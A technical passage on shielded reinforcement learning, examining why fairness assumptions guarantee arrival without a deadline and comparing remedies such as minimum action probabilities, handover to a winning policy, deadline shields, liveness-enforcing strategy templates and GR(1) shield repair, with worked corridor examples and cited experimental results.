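An agent that makes progress only through rare mistakes can satisfy the reach-avoid specification and still be useless, because the guarantee of arrival has no deadline, as Carr and colleagues acknowledge. Even in the room, no deadline covers all fair agents, so guaranteeing one requires a stronger assumption than fairness. For any number T, an agent may wait for T steps and only then start tossing its coin. It is fair and arrives almost surely, but is certain to miss a deadline of T steps. The problem affects liveness properties in general. Chatterjee, Henzinger and Horn (2009) point out in *Finitary Winning in Omega Regular Games* that a component can satisfy such a property and still be unsatisfactory in practice because its response time has no limit.

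### Agents with a minimum probability for every action

The earlier proof for agents that make fresh random choices also shows how long they take. Suppose the agent gives every allowed action a probability of at least d, the target is never more than n steps away, and each outcome on the way has a probability of at least p. Then the chance that the agent misses the target for k blocks of n steps is at most

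(1 − (dp)ⁿ)ᵏ,

and the average number of steps is at most n/(dp)ⁿ. For the coin-tossing agent in the room, n = 1 and d = p = 1/2, which gives an average of at most 4 steps. This is the exact value.

The distance n matters most because it is in the exponent. Suppose the target is ten steps away, every action has only one possible outcome, and the agent picks uniformly among four actions. The bound on the average arrival time is about 10.5 million steps, and the agent needs up to 48 million steps to arrive with 99 percent probability. If a shield blocks two of the four actions in every state, d rises to 1/2 and the bound on the average falls to 10,240 steps. A shield can therefore make arrival much faster, but only where it blocks actions.

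The bound holds only if d is fixed. If the agent explores less and less, the average time can be infinite even for a fair agent, as in the room with probabilities of 1/(t+1).

### A corridor that sends the agent back

A corridor has n rooms, with the target at the far end. In each room, one action leads forward and the other leads back to the first room, so the agent has to choose correctly n times in a row to reach the target. There are no bad states, so the shield allows both actions in every room.

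Let r be the probability of the correct choice, and let Eₙ be the average number of steps through n rooms. To get through n rooms, the agent first has to get through n−1, and then it takes one more step. With probability 1−r, that step sends it back to the beginning. So

Eₙ = Eₙ₋₁ + 1 + (1−r)Eₙ,

which gives Eₙ = (Eₙ₋₁ + 1)/r and, since E₀ = 0,

Eₙ = (r⁻ⁿ − 1)/(1 − r).

An agent that chooses uniformly has r = 1/2. An ε-greedy agent with ε = 0.1 has r = 0.05 if it prefers to go back, and r = 0.95 if it prefers to go forward:

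| Rooms | r = 0.95 | r = 0.5 | r = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5.8 | 62 | about 3.4 million |
| 10 | 13.4 | 2,046 | about 10¹³ |
| 20 | 35.8 | about 2.1 million | about 10²⁶ |

All three agents are fair. At one step per second, the agent that prefers to go back would need about 340,000 years on average for ten rooms.

Liu and Brunskill (2018), in *When Simple Exploration is Sample Efficient*, call the same corridor a "chain MDP" and give the same growth rate for uniform choices, 2ⁿ. They compare it to Montezuma's Revenge, a video game notoriously hard for learning agents, because a player who dies in the game goes back to the start.

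The reward does not help the agent until it has found the target once. *Efficient exploration with Double Uncertain Value Networks* (2017) makes this point with a stricter version of the corridor, where any error ends the episode. The paper assumes that an agent with no reward to learn from keeps choosing at random. With ten choices to get right, the agent succeeds in one episode out of 1,024 on average.

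### When random exploration is fast enough

The corridor is slow because of its layout as well as its length. Suppose an error moves the agent back by only one room, or leaves it in place if it is in the first room. An agent that chooses uniformly then takes n(n+1) steps on average, which is 110 for ten rooms instead of 2,046.

Liu and Brunskill generalise this. They call actions *locally symmetric* if, for any two states, the actions leading from the first to the second can be matched one to one with actions that lead back with the same probability. An agent that moves at random then has no states that it visits only extremely rarely, and it covers the whole environment in a number of steps that grows only polynomially with the numbers of states and actions. Most grid worlds have this property. The video game Pong, which agents with simple exploration learn easily, also has it under strong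 simplifications.

This result assumes uniform choices and may not hold once the agent has learned a preference. *Adaptive Reward-Poisoning Attacks against Reinforcement Learning* (2020) considers an attacker who manipulates the rewards until an ε-greedy agent prefers the wrong direction along a chain of states. It shows that the time to reach the far end then grows exponentially with the length of the chain, even though each wrong step moves the agent back only one state. For five rooms and ε = 0.1, the paper's recursion gives about 2.9 million steps, compared with 30 for uniform choices.

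In *Guarantees for Epsilon-Greedy Reinforcement Learning with Function Approximation*, Dann, Mansour and colleagues (2022) prove general bounds for simple exploration. They define α, which measures how easily an exploring agent can discover that its current policy is not the best. The number of episodes the agent needs grows like 1/α², and they prove an almost matching lower bound. In the worst case, α shrinks like (ε/A)^(H/2), where A is the number of actions and H the length of an episode, so 1/α² grows like (A/ε)ᴴ. With two actions, ε = 0.1 and H = 10, this is 20¹⁰, or about 10¹³, much as in the corridor.

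In practice α can be far larger, because the agent only has to find a slightly better policy near its current one. Suppose the corridor gives a reward for every step forward, and the agent learns to go forward in a room as soon as it has done so once. It then needs between 20 and 32 attempts on average for each new room, or about 255 for all ten rooms.

Letting ε shrink makes the lower bounds worse. *MESA* (2024) analyses a game in which several agents must coordinate to earn a high reward. With a fixed ε, the lower bound on the number of steps is proportional to the number of actions, but with ε = 1/t it is exponential in that number. This is because the probabilities 1/t add up very slowly. An agent that explores at this rate needs about 270 million steps to make 20 random choices on average.

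No learning algorithm is fast in every environment. Laidlaw, Russell and Dragan (2023), in *Bridging Reinforcement Learning Theory and Practice with the Effective Horizon*, prove that for every algorithm there is a deterministic environment with A actions and episodes of T steps in which it needs at least T(⌈Aᵀ/2⌉ − 1) steps for an even chance of finding the best policy. With two actions and ten steps, this is 5,110. Only one sequence of actions earns a reward there, and the agent may have to try almost every sequence to find it. But such an environment must have a huge number of states. In the corridor, an agent that keeps a map and heads for actions it has not yet tried needs at most 220 steps. This follows from a bound that Laidlaw and colleagues quote for an algorithm of this kind, which is the number of states times the number of actions times the length of an episode.

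Laidlaw and colleagues also wanted to know why random exploration so often works. They computed complete models of 155 environments from common benchmarks, including Atari games, and ran PPO on each for up to 5 million steps. They then tested whether judging each action as if all later actions would be random is enough to find the best policy. It was enough in 104 environments. PPO found the best policy in 80 of those 104, but in only 15 of the other 51.

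The corridor belongs to the first group, since going forward is better than going back even if the agent acts randomly afterwards. It is still hard, because random attempts succeed so rarely that the agent needs many of them to notice the difference. Laidlaw and colleagues therefore define the *effective horizon*, which combines the number of steps ahead the agent must search exhaustively with the number of random attempts it must make from there. For most of their environments, this is much smaller than the length of an episode. *The Effective Horizon Explains Deep RL Performance in Stochastic Environments* (2023) extends the analysis to random outcomes.

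Purely random exploration fails in some environments. *Search Inspired Exploration in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports one where success required systematic coverage of states and actions, which agents achieved with an internal reward for exploring but not with random exploration alone.

### Experiments in six grid worlds

The main evidence on shielded agents comes from Carr and colleagues, who tested five learning methods on six tasks from Junges and colleagues. In each task, an agent with limited observations moves on a grid. It may have to cross the grid without running out of fuel (Refuel), find the exit of a maze full of traps (Obstacle), or reach a door before a faster robot catches it (Evade). The learning methods were REINFORCE (a basic policy-gradient method), DQN, DDQN, PPO and a version of SAC. Most episodes had a limit of 100 steps, but the limit in Evade was 350.

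With REINFORCE, they counted how often the agent entered a bad state, averaged over the six tasks. In two of the settings they removed the shield partway through training, either all at once after 1,000 episodes or by applying it with a gradually falling probability:

| Setting | Violations during learning | Violations after learning |
|---|---|---|
| No shield | 3,153 | 1,023 |
| Shield throughout | 0 | 0 |
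| Shield removed suddenly | 1,867 | 502 |
| Shield removed gradually | 27 | 5 |

An episode can contain at most one violation, so without a shield about 63 percent of the 5,000 training episodes ended in a bad state. The zero violation counts match the theory's prediction, but they concern only the avoid half of the specification. The evidence on the reach half is more mixed.

In Evade, an agent that chose randomly among the actions its shield allowed reached the door in about 8 percent of episodes, compared with 1 percent for a random agent without a shield. If every further stretch of 350 steps had the same 8 percent chance of success, the shielded agent would need 56 of them, or nearly 20,000 steps, to reach the door with 99 percent probability. The shield made little difference to learning in this task because, as Carr and colleagues explain, it often blocks nothing, and the actions it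 does block rarely lead to a collision. They list the slow arrival as a limitation of shielding, since a shield doesn't steer the agent towards its reward.

Obstacle has only 37 states, compared with 4,232 in Evade, and its shield helps more. The random agent took about 47 steps to reach the exit with the shield, and crashed after about 12 without it. The shield kept the agent alive long enough to reach the exit, so the higher number doesn't mean the shield slowed it down. If the average of 47 excludes episodes that hit the 100-step limit, the true average is higher.

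In Refuel, very short episodes favoured the agent without a shield. It often reached the goal in under 13 steps by driving on with too little fuel for a safe return and relying on lucky movements. The shield forces the agent to turn back and recharge while it can still return safely, so it may need several attempts, and in very short episodes it never reached the goal. This disadvantage shrank as Carr and colleagues allowed longer episodes.

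Partial observation and rare rewards also slowed the agents down. When Carr and colleagues gave REINFORCE the full state, it quickly learned the best policy in all six tasks, even without a shield. Rewarding the agent for getting closer to the target sped up early learning, but it sometimes led to a worse final policy and seemed to encourage unshielded agents to take risks.

Junges and colleagues had earlier let shielded agents move randomly through the same kinds of grid. They report that all runs avoided the bad states and eventually reached the target, "albeit after many steps". This result agrees with the theorem, but they give no arrival times.

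### What a cut-off episode can show

The theorem is about infinite runs, so an episode that ends after 100 steps without reaching the target does not contradict it, because the agent might have arrived later. The 92 percent failure rate in Evade is therefore compatible with a guarantee of arrival with probability one, as a 100 percent rate would have been.

Successful episodes are only limited evidence for the guarantee. Carr and colleagues evaluated their agents on ten episodes at a time. An agent that missed the target in 1 percent of episodes would still succeed in all ten about 90 percent of the time.

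Cutting off episodes also changes the task. If the agent must arrive within a single episode, its situation includes the number of steps left, and a state with a path to the target may no longer have one that is short enough. In the corridor with ten rooms, no agent can succeed in an episode of nine steps, however fair it is. With longer episodes, the agent that chooses uniformly can succeed, but each cut-off costs it the progress it has made:

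| Episode limit | Chance of success per episode | Average total steps until the first success |
|---|---|---|
| 9 | 0 | never succeeds |
| 10 | 0.1% | 10,240 |
| 100 | 4.4% | about 2,200 |
| none | 100% | 2,046 |

The general bound n/(dp)ⁿ also gives 10,240 for this corridor. The bound is pessimistic because it counts only the ten-step blocks in which the agent makes every choice correctly, as if the agent were reset after each block.

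An engineer who needs the agent to arrive within an episode therefore needs a different guarantee. Carr and colleagues mention in a footnote that one can also compute shields for a finite number of steps.

### Bounded fairness

A fairness assumption can also limit how long a step is postponed. Alur and Henzinger (1998), in *Finitary Fairness*, observe that a fair, deterministic scheduler with finite memory cannot postpone a process for arbitrarily long. They call a run *strongly k-bounded* if it includes each step at least once in any k consecutive occasions when that step is possible. For an agent, this means taking every allowed action at least once in any k consecutive visits to a state. The agent that alternates between waiting and going satisfies this with k = 2, while the agent that goes at steps 1, 10, 100 and so on does not satisfy it for any k.

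For a fixed k, bounded fairness is a safety property, so a log can show that an agent has violated it, which is impossible for ordinary fairness. An agent that has waited k times in a row in the room has broken the rule, whatever it does later. *Finitary fairness* is the weaker assumption that some such k exists, without saying which. No log can rule this out, because k could be larger than the longest run of waits in the log.

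If every action has only one possible outcome, bounded fairness sets a deadline for reaching the target that holds on every run. Suppose there are S states besides the target, and the target can be reached from each in at most n steps. After S·kⁿ steps, an agent that has not reached the target has visited some state at least kⁿ times. It has therefore taken the first action on the path from that state to the target at least kⁿ⁻¹ times, the second at least kⁿ⁻² times, and so on. It must reach the target within S·kⁿ + n steps.

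This deadline can still be very long. In the corridor, the slowest agent that obeys the rule goes forward only on every kth visit to each room. It visits the last room k times, the one before it k² times, and the first room kⁿ times. The total is

k + k² + … + kⁿ,

which equals the earlier average with r = 1/k. For k = 2 and ten rooms, this is again 2,046 steps, but the number is now a maximum instead of an average.

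With random outcomes, there is no guaranteed deadline, because every attempt to leave the room may fail. But the average time is at most 2k steps, since the agent tries at least once in every k steps and succeeds half the time. To bound the average time in any finite MDP, we can adapt a construction by Alur and Henzinger. We add counters to the state that record how long the agent has neglected each action, make overdue actions compulsory, and exclude choices that would later make two actions overdue at once. The enlarged MDP is still finite, and every policy in it reaches the target almost surely. So for some N and some c > 0, every policy reaches the target within N steps with probability at least c, wherever it starts. The average time is therefore at most N/c.

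Alur and Henzinger designed their counters for proofs about programs. One of their example programs repeatedly adds 1 to a number, then counts back down to zero, and may idle along the way. The scheduler determines how many times it adds 1. Under weak fairness, the program always stops but can take arbitrarily long. If the scheduler never postpones an available step more than b times in a row, their proof gives a limit of 2b² + 2b + 1 steps, or 221 for b = 10. *Positive Almost-Sure Termination* uses the same construction for programs with random choices, on the grounds that a realistic fair scheduler would take each option within some fixed number of tries.

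Alur and Henzinger show that a program with finitely many states satisfies a temporal-logic formula under finitary fairness exactly when it satisfies the formula under ordinary fairness. An engineer working with a finite model therefore needs finitary fairness, the stronger assumption, only to prove how soon an agent arrives, since ordinary fairness is enough to prove that it eventually does. When a program has unlimited memory, finitary fairness can make more properties provable. Alur and Henzinger give an algorithm that, under finitary fairness, lets processes agree on a common value even if some of them fail, which no algorithm can achieve under ordinary weak fairness in their setting.

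Random exploration does not satisfy bounded fairness. Alur and Henzinger note that a scheduler that tosses a coin at every step forever is fair with probability one but boundedly fair with probability zero, because it almost surely produces runs of heads of every length. An ε-greedy agent has the same problem in any state it keeps returning to. To make it boundedly fair, an engineer can add a counter that forces a neglected action before the wait exceeds the bound.

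A small k makes the agent take bad actions often, which lowers its reward, while a large k postpones the deadline. In the corridor with five rooms, k = 20 allows the agent up to 3.4 million steps, and k = 1,000 allows it about 10¹⁵.

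## Ways to guarantee progress without assuming fairness

An engineer who cannot prove that an agent is fair can add a mechanism that brings the agent to the target regardless of its policy. The options are a minimum probability for every allowed action, a handover to a policy that provably wins, a shield with a deadline, and a shield that enforces liveness.

Each of these methods requires someone to choose a number. In the room example, a shield could allow one wait before it requires *go*, or two, or a million. All these shields guarantee arrival, and each allows more than the one before. But a shield that allowed everything any of them allows would let the agent wait forever. *Measuring Permissiveness in Parity Games* (2011) notes that, in general, a most permissive winning strategy need not exist.

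Zeitler, Miller and colleagues (2024) show in *Optimizing Rewards while meeting ω-regular Constraints* that rewards lead to the same difficulty, using a similar example. Suppose each wait earns 1 point, nothing else earns anything, and a reward i steps in the future is multiplied by λⁱ, for some λ below 1. Waiting forever earns 1/(1−λ), more than any policy that arrives almost surely. But a policy that waits long enough before leaving can get as close to this total as we like, so no policy is best among those that arrive almost surely.

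### A minimum probability for every action

The simplest remedy is a wrapper that makes any policy pick a random allowed action with probability ε, even after training. This is ε-greedy exploration with a constant ε, so the agent is fair. In the room, an agent that would otherwise always wait arrives after 4/ε steps on average.

The wrapper needs only the list of allowed actions, but it costs reward. Until its first random choice, the agent behaves exactly as it would without it. If rewards lie between 0 and some maximum, the wrapper therefore costs at most a share

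ε/(1 − λ + λε)

of the largest possible discounted reward. With λ = 0.99, this is about 9 percent for ε = 0.001 and 1 percent for ε = 0.0001. With the smaller value, though, the waiting agent needs 40,000 steps on average to leave the room.

An agent that sees its state does not need a fixed minimum probability for each useful action. *Concurrent Permissive Strategy Templates* (2026), which studies games where two players move at the same time, requires only that the minimum probabilities of the useful actions add up to infinity over the agent's visits. The paper's examples show that even this condition excludes some winning strategies.

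### Handing over to a policy that wins

An engineer can also let the agent choose freely among the actions its reach-avoid shield allows for N steps and then, if it has not reached the target, hand control to a policy that does so with probability one from every state in the winning region. The shield keeps the agent inside that region, so the policy can take over from any state the agent is in. The handover can happen after a fixed time, when the battery runs low, or when an operator presses a button, as long as it eventually happens. With a shield that only ensures safety, the handover could come too late, because the agent might already be in the closet and unable to reach the target.

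Finding a winning policy does not require knowing the probabilities. It is enough to compute, for each state, the fewest steps in which allowed actions could lead to the target. The agent then always chooses an allowed action that could bring it one step closer. From every state, this gives it at least a fixed positive chance of reaching the target within a fixed number of steps. An agent that cannot see its state can instead choose uniformly at random among the allowed actions.

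The waiting agent leaves the room after N + 2 steps on average. Its advantage over random choices is larger in the ten-room corridor where errors send the agent back to the start. A handover after 1,000 steps brings any agent to the target by step 1,010, while an ε-greedy agent with the wrong preference needs about 10¹³ steps without a handover.

Zeitler and colleagues show that a policy can guarantee progress while giving up little reward. Their policy maximises reward inside the winning region for k steps and then switches to a winning policy. Only rewards after the switch can be lost, so if rewards lie between 0 and r, the loss is at most rλᵏ/(1−λ). (The published proof has k+1 in the exponent, which makes the bound slightly too small.) With a discount factor of λ = 0.99, switching after 459 steps loses at most 1 percent of the largest possible total reward.

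They also prove that a policy without a clock can earn exactly the same reward as the handover policy. In each state, it takes each action with probability equal to the discounted number of times the handover policy takes that action there, divided by the discounted number of times the handover policy visits that state. If waiting in the room earns 1 point and k = 459, the policy without a clock goes about once in 5,000 steps. It arrives after about 10,000 steps on average, compared with 461 for the handover policy.

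An agent can also learn when to switch. Zeitler and colleagues penalised episodes that missed the goal and let the agent observe the elapsed time. In three of their tasks, simulated aircraft followed a leader and earned reward for using an experimental controller instead of a safe one. The table compares the best policies that PPO found:

| Task | Without the penalty: reward, success | With the penalty: reward, success |
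|---|---|---|
| Reach a region near the leader | 78%, 2% | 53%, 100% |
| The same, past two obstacles | 94%, 20% | 89%, 100% |
| Two aircraft keep visiting the region, never too close together | 99%, 0% | 59%, 100% |

Reward is given as a share of the maximum. The success rates are measurements, so they do not replace a proof, but they show how much reward an agent can give up to reach a goal when the two conflict.

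### Shields with a deadline

Carr and colleagues mention shields for a finite number of steps and for a limited total cost. To enforce a deadline, one adds the number of remaining steps to the state. A state with k steps left is winning if some action leads only to states that are winning with k−1 steps left. Missing the deadline is a safety violation, so the usual backward computation applies, and for a fixed deadline there is a most permissive shield. *Down the Borel Hierarchy* (2012) uses the same idea for more complicated games. It limits how high the losing player's score may rise, solves the resulting safety game, and obtains a strategy that covers every winning strategy within that limit.

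No such shield exists for the original room, because the go action can fail any number of times. If the room also had a ladder that always led to the target, a shield with a deadline of ten steps would let the waiting agent wait nine times and then allow it only to take the ladder.

Without a ladder, the engineer has to accept some risk. Suppose the agent must arrive within ten steps with probability 99 percent. Seven attempts are enough, because the probability that all seven fail is 0.8 percent. The shield can therefore allow waiting while at least eight steps remain. The waiting agent then waits three times and goes until it arrives or runs out of time. This is harder to arrange in larger models. Heck and colleagues prove that, in general, a shield for probabilistic safety cannot be both safe and maximally permissive.

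Deadlines also enlarge the model. The task Evade has 4,232 states and episodes of up to 350 steps, which makes about 1.5 million combinations of state and step count, even before counting belief supports. A limit on total cost avoids counting steps, but it forces progress only if every step has a positive cost. If waiting has zero cost, the agent can wait forever without reaching the limit.

In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Shields* (2018), the "finite horizon" is the number of steps ahead for which the shield assesses danger, not a deadline for reaching the goal.

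### Shields that raise the probability of progress

In *Follow the STARs*, Anand and colleagues enforce liveness on a trained policy without changing it. They first compute a *strategy template* from the transition graph. The template lists unsafe actions, which the agent must never take; *co-live* actions, which it may take only finitely often; and the live groups described earlier, which it must not neglect forever.

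At each step the shield adjusts the policy's probabilities:

1. It sets the probability of every unsafe action to zero.
2. It lowers the probability of a co-live action by γ for each time the agent has taken it.
3. It raises the probability of each action in a live group by γ for each visit to the group's states since the agent last took an action from the group.
4. It rescales the results to add up to 1, removes every action whose share is at most a threshold θ, and rescales again.

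The enforcement parameter γ controls how quickly the shield becomes insistent, and an operator can change it while the agent runs.

In the room, the live group contains only go. After c waits in a row, the waiting agent goes with probability γc/(1+γc), apart from the effect of the threshold. With γ = 0.1 and θ = 0.05, it first goes after about 5 steps on average and reaches the target after about 11. After 190 waits in a row, the probability of wait has fallen to 0.05, so the shield removes that action. The agent therefore tries to leave at least once in any 191 steps, which is bounded fairness towards go.

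The method can still be slow over long distances, because each counter returns to zero after a success. In the ten-room corridor, the template has one live group per room. With the same parameters, an agent that always prefers to go back moves forward on about one in five visits to each room and needs about 23 million steps on average. Even with a huge γ, it would go back on every other visit and need 2,046 steps.

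Anand and colleagues prove that the interference can be made small. For any fixed length and any ε > 0, γ and θ can be chosen so that the probability of each beginning of that length which could still lead to success falls by at most ε. If the agent can reach the goal from every state, its discounted reward also stays within ε of the original. The same holds for its average reward per step if it can also keep moving between the rewarding states and the goal.

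They tested the method in three environments. In FactoryBot, a robot on a grid collects rewards, and the shield requires it to keep visiting a green region. They generated 383 grids with sides of 5 to 13 cells, 194 with the rewards close to the green region and 189 with the rewards far away, and ran the robot for 100,000 steps on each. Raising γ led to more visits and less reward, especially when the rewards were far from the green region. They compared the shield with a naive method that adds randomness to the policy, much like the minimum-probability wrapper. At a similar reward, the robot visited the green region far more often with the shield than with the naive method. Adding more randomness did not help the naive method much, because the robot wandered all over the grid.

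In Overcooked-AI, a cooperative cooking game used to test how the method scales, computing the shield took about an hour for the largest kitchens, which had up to 2.2 million states.

In LunarLander, a spacecraft has to land on a pad at a random position. The policy had learned only to land safely somewhere. Anand and colleagues computed the shield from a crude 60 × 60 grid that ignores six of the eight state variables, including speed. They compared it on 200 random starts with a safety shield that was meant to keep the craft inside the environment and prevent it from landing off the pad:

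| Setting | Landed on the pad | Average steps to land there |
|---|---|---|
| No shield | 10.5% | 5,868 |
| Safety shield | 31% | 8,082 |
| Liveness shield | 87% | 4,650 |

No guarantee applies here, because the grid does not describe the real dynamics. But the result suggests that a rough idea of the right direction can be more useful than a correct list of prohibitions.

### GR(1) shields and their repair

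Georgescu and colleagues write their requirements in GR(1), short for Generalized Reactivity of rank 1. A GR(1) specification has the form "assumptions → guarantees". The assumptions describe the environment and the guarantees describe the system, and each side has three parts:

- a condition on the start,
- rules for every single step, of the form G ρ, and
- conditions that must hold infinitely often, GF J₁ ∧ GF J₂ ∧ …

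The last part of the assumptions is a fairness assumption about the environment. With the restricted form, finding a controller takes polynomial time, compared with doubly exponential time for temporal logic in general, so a program can recompute the shield while the agent is running.

In the mine pump example, Georgescu and colleagues consider the liveness requirement that high water must always eventually clear. No controller can guarantee this if methane may stay forever, since the pump must stay off while methane is present. They therefore assume that methane is infinitely often absent for two steps in a row. Their monitor can warn the operator if this has not happened for a long time.

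Engineers can use the result of GR(1) synthesis as a controller or as a shield. The controller follows one fixed winning strategy and so enforces every guarantee. The shield allows all actions that keep the system in the winning region, so in the room example it lets the waiting agent wait forever. An engineer could combine the two by handing control to the controller after N steps.

Georgescu and colleagues tested repair on a simulated mine where pumping cost more when energy was expensive. During training, methane and high water never occurred together, but during evaluation they could. The DQN agents trained for 200,000 steps with each of ten random seeds. An episode counted as a success if the pump stayed off whenever there was methane and ran whenever there was high water without methane:

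| Controller | Reward in evaluation | Successful episodes |
|---|---|---|
| DQN without a shield | −672 | 0% |
| DQN with the original shield, which allows anything when its rules conflict | −747 | 0% |
| DQN with the repairing shield | −765 | 100% |
| Fixed controller for the repaired specification | −1,018 | 100% |

The last two rows show why one might prefer a permissive shield to a controller. Both followed the rules, but the shield left the learning agent free to choose when to pump, and the agent chose better times than the controller did.

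Their other test used the video game Seaquest, in which a submarine rescues divers and must not run out of oxygen. In the evaluation, oxygen began to fall twice as fast once it reached a certain level. Agents with the original shield ran out of oxygen in every episode, while those with the repairing shield never did. The repair achieved this by weakening the requirement to reach divers at depths the submarine could no longer visit safely, so it can restore a guarantee by giving up part of the liveness goal. The success rates in both experiments measure only compliance with safety rules, so they don't show that the agents made progress.

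### The waiting agent under each method

| Method | What the waiting agent does in the original room | Average steps to the target |
|---|---|---|
| Reach-avoid shield alone | waits forever | never arrives |
| Minimum probability, ε = 0.1 | goes once in 20 steps on average | 40 |
| Handover after 100 steps | waits 100 times, then goes | 102 |
| Ten-step deadline with 99% probability | waits 3 times, then goes | arrives in time with probability 99.2% |
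| Strategy template, γ = 0.1, θ = 0.05 | goes about every fifth step | about 11 |
| GR(1) shield | waits forever | never arrives |

### Goals that recur

Many robots have to reach their target repeatedly, for example to deliver parcels or recharge. In temporal logic, their goal is GF target instead of F target.

A minimum probability for every action still guarantees progress if the agent can always get back to the target. Anand and colleagues go further and state that any policy that gives every action a positive probability meets such goals almost surely, though visits to the target may be extremely rare. Their claim holds if the action probabilities in each state are fixed, but not if they shrink too fast.

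Random choices can also defeat a goal. Suppose the robot must keep delivering parcels but may use a noisy lift only finitely often. No finite number of rides breaks this rule, so a shield that blocks only actions that make the goal unachievable never blocks the lift. If the robot must choose each allowed action with at least some minimum probability, it then uses the lift infinitely often and violates the goal. Any other fair agent that keeps returning to the lift also fails. Strategy templates handle this case by treating the lift as a co-live action, which the shield gradually phases out.

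Zeitler and colleagues prove their results for recurring goals using a permanent handover of control. This sacrifices little reward when later rewards count for less, but if the average reward per step matters, the agent's own policy contributes nothing after the switch. The engineer can instead return control to the agent after each visit to the target and restart the clock. Each round still ends at the target with probability one, so the visits never stop. Restarting a deadline in the same way turns the goal into "visit the target at least once in every N steps".

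Anand and colleagues designed their method for recurring goals, but one of their theorems is too strong. According to the 2026 version, suitable parameters can make the goal occur in at least 1/n of all steps, where n is the number of states. Suppose going always succeeds and the target sends the agent straight back to the room. With these two states, the agent should be at the target in at least half of all steps. But the counter is at zero whenever the agent returns, so an agent that nearly always prefers to wait will nearly always wait once before going. It is then at the target in only about a third of all steps.

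### The case for the plain assumption

*Compositional shield synthesis for safe reinforcement learning in partial observability* still relied on the fairness assumption in 2025, even though these methods can guarantee progress without it. One advantage of assuming fairness is that the theorem about fair agents needs only the transition graph. But the minimum-probability wrapper, the handover and the strategy templates also need only the graph. Among these methods, only a deadline with a permitted risk requires the transition probabilities.

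The stronger argument for a classical shield is that it interferes least. Heck and colleagues note that it never blocks the actions of an agent that already satisfies the specification. A shield that enforces liveness has to overrule some agents that would have succeeded. For example, the template shield removes the "wait" action after 190 waits, even if the agent would have left ten steps later without intervention.

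This matters most during training, because a counter or clock changes which actions are available in the same state. If the agent cannot see the counter or clock, the environment's rules seem to change. Zeitler and colleagues showed their agents the elapsed time partly for this reason, but that gives the agent more states to learn about. A plain shield always allows the same actions in the same state.

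A handover disrupts less after training. If it is set well beyond the agent's usual arrival time, it rarely takes effect, but it still guarantees arrival without any assumption about how the agent explores.
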